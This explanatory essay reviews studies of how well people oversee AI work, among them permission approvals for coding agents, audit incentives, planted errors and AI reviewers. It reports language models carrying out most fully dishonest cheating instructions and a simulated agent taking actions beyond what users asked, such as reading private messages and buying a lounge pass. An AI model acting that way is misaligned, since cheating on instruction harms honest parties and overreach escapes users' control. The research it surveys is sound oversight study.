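In the die-roll task, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, carried out 93 per cent of fully dishonest instructions. People carried out 42 per cent, even though they could earn a bonus by complying. In the tax game, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, showed the same pattern. Current models may respond differently, but an overseer whose assistant obeys every instruction loses the check provided by an employee who is reluctant to cheat.

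General reminders to behave ethically often failed to stop the models from cheating. The most effective safeguard was to add an explicit ban on cheating in the particular task to the user's prompt. A dishonest overseer would leave this out, so the firm would have to add it automatically. The firm could also require overseers to write specific rules instead of broad goals, since far more people were honest when they had to spell out what the program should report.

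### Lying to a machine that checks

A firm might use AI to check whether its labellers and reviewers are honest. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025) tested how 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany responded to such checks. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One student per session won €15 times their reported number, subject to a check by either the experimenter or a computer program.

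Higher reports were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. Some students knew these rules, while others knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to cut the prize. The researchers had secretly put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, and after each session they counted the remaining cards. This showed that every report above 2 was a lie.

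| Who checked | Rules | Students | Share who lied | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Known | 48 | 48% | 3.06 |
| A program | Known | 41 | 49% | 3.17 |
| A person | Hidden | 43 | 40% | 3.21 |
| A program | Hidden | 38 | 58% | 4.16 |

The share of people who lied did not differ significantly between the groups, but the size of their lies did. When a program checked reports using hidden rules, 18 of the 22 liars claimed a 6. When the rules were known, most liars told smaller lies, perhaps because they knew these were safer.

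The evidence that hidden rules lead to bigger lies to a program is strong (p < 0.0001). The evidence that, when the rules are hidden, people tell bigger lies to a program than to a person is weaker (p = 0.044), and it compares only 22 liars in one group with 17 in the other. An experimenter looked at the card even when a program ran the rest of the check, so a fully automatic check might have a different effect.

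A firm that uses AI to check labellers should therefore probably tell them how often it checks, what counts as an error and what happens when it finds one, while keeping secret which items it will check. But clear rules don't help if they show that lying earns more than honesty. A student who drew a 2 and claimed a 6 had a 40 per cent chance of a penalty, but the average prize was still €60, compared with €30 for honesty. About half of the students who knew the rules lied. Labels are also harder to check than cards, especially in borderline cases.

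### Approving without reading

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the longer plans the agent proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to some decisions than others. However, they may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

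Planted errors give better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for this check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

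Qualified professionals also miss planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, such as mistaking a dangerous complication of diabetes for a stomach bug. The doctors missed two thirds of these errors on average, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor corrected all four.

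At least 65 per cent of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45 per cent sent any given faulty draft unedited. For each faulty draft, therefore, at least 20 per cent of the doctors made edits but left the error in. They had presumably read at least part of the draft, so approving drafts without reading them can't explain every missed error.

People can review AI output well in some conditions. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human checks cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Reviewers may have been more alert because errors were so common. They may also have remembered the conversation, whereas a doctor who reads a drafted reply has to judge the patient's case afresh.

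The approval rate also depends on how a system asks for permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. When the system asked about these actions, people approved 40 per cent of them if they decided on every action and 46 per cent if an AI handled the routine ones.

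People who set their own rules in advance saw fewer requests (10.9 on average, compared with 18 for those who decided on everything), but they still approved 67 per cent of the requests about these seven actions. Fewer interruptions therefore didn't make them stricter. The comparison is imperfect because Yan didn't assign everyone in this group at random, and because its members saw only requests that their own rules hadn't settled.

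None of these figures measures dishonesty. When the system asked 31 people in that group about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, all of them said yes, but they may simply have thought it was a good idea. The doctors had no obvious reason to want a patient to receive bad advice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent.

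Some users can't make an informed decision even if they try. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which is risky but not deceptive when users do it on their own computers. In 31, the request for approval didn't explain what the command would do.

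### When does careful review pay?

Suppose a firm pays a reviewer a fixed amount per item. Reading an item properly takes ten minutes, which the reviewer could use to earn £3 on other work. If audits always revealed whether the reviewer had read an item, a purely selfish reviewer would read it when:

audit rate × penalty > £3

The firm would have to set the penalty above £60 if it audited 5 per cent of items, or audit more than 10 per cent if the penalty were £30.

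In practice, an audit usually shows only whether the reviewer missed an error. If the AI's work was sound, an unread approval looks the same as a careful one. The condition then becomes:

audit rate × share of items with errors × chance that a careful reader finds the error × penalty > £3

Suppose 2 per cent of items contain an error and a careful reader finds 80 per cent of them. The required penalty rises sharply:

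| What the firm checks | Penalty at which reading starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 5% of items, and it can tell whether the reviewer read them | £60 |
| 5% of items, and it can see only missed errors | £3,750 |
| Every item, and it can see only missed errors | £187.50 |
| Errors that it planted in 5% of items | £75 |

The problem gets worse as AI improves. If only 0.2 per cent of items contained errors, the £3,750 penalty would have to be £37,500. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that when pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to keep people working carefully grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

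One proposal is for firms to make the AI's output wrong on purpose in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct it. The reward for reading the output then depends on how many errors the firm plants, not on how many the AI makes. Ordinary hidden test questions don't always give reviewers this incentive to read, since copying the AI's answer may be enough to pass them.

Planted errors also have drawbacks. A careful reviewer who misses a fifth of them would lose an average of 75p per item under the £75 penalty, so the firm would have to pay more to keep honest reviewers. The errors must also look like the AI's real mistakes, and the firm has to remove any that reviewers miss before anyone uses the work.

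Raising the penalty for unread approvals may achieve little if the firm decides as it goes along whether to audit. Suppose an audit costs £6, always detects an unread approval, and saves the firm £60 when it finds one. The firm gains from auditing only if more than 10 per cent of approvals are unread. With a £60 penalty, reviewers gain from skipping only if the audit rate is below 5 per cent, so the two sides settle at 10 per cent unread and 5 per cent audited. If the firm doubles the penalty to £120, audits fall to 2.5 per cent but the share of unread approvals stays at 10 per cent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties". A firm can avoid it by committing to an audit rate in advance.

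Paying people to think for themselves can also backfire. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 180 people identified distorted images with advice from an AI. Participants who earned a bonus for each correct answer they claimed to have worked out themselves were slightly less accurate than those without a bonus (63.2 against 64.3 per cent). Some collected the bonus for answers they had copied from the AI. A bonus offered only when the AI was unsure raised accuracy slightly, to 65.3 per cent.

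These calculations describe a reviewer who cares only about money. Many people would read the items anyway because they take pride in their work or would feel guilty about skipping them.

### Second reviewers and separate pay

A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each misses 65 per cent of errors independently, both will miss about 42 per cent (0.65 × 0.65). But an error that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the next, and the second reviewer may relax because somebody has already approved the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which a lawyer had unknowingly cited non-existent court cases and the trial court had relied on them in its order. A firm can at least hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has finished.

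In Anthropic's test, people were less likely to catch a dangerous command if the automated check had missed it. The check missed 116 dangerous commands. People caught only six of these, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's.

Dishonest approval calls for a different remedy, because a reviewer who profits from approving work may do so even when they see its faults clearly. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

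The researchers tested a reform in a trial with 473 factories. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, the reform assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some of their reports. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Under the reform, auditors reported more truthfully and factories reduced their pollution. The trial tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making auditors financially independent of the factories and how much from the rechecks or the bonus.

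A similar conflict arises when a team that wants to launch an AI product chooses the reviewers who approve it. The firm could have another department assign and pay the reviewers. This would reduce the pressure on them to approve a product they know is faulty, but it wouldn't help them find faults they can't see.

No experiment seems to have tested whether people review AI work more carefully when each approval carries a reviewer's name. Naming reviewers might deter deliberate false approvals, since people seem to want to avoid looking dishonest. But lawyers answer by name for what they file, and *Flow-by-Flow* reports that courts are still dealing with a growing number of invented citations. Naming reviewers also does harm if it makes them responsible for more items than they have time to read.

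### Help from AI

AI can find errors that people miss, and several systems together find more errors than one system alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, and checking them could take up much of the time that the systems save.

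False alarms are a drawback of AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best human reviewer of each paper, but the best human reviewers were right 92 per cent of the time, 6 to 10 percentage points more often than the AI reviewers. Somebody therefore still had to check the AI's criticisms.

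An AI check can also leave people with fewer but harder decisions. Anthropic's check blocks risky commands itself and returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. People may pay more attention to rare requests than to hundreds of routine ones, but Yan's experiment gives some reason for doubt.

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every AI system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. *For the record* notes that people also find omissions hard to spot in clinical records. Adding more human or AI reviewers may therefore do little to catch these errors. A list of what each item must contain, written before anyone sees the AI's work, might help more.
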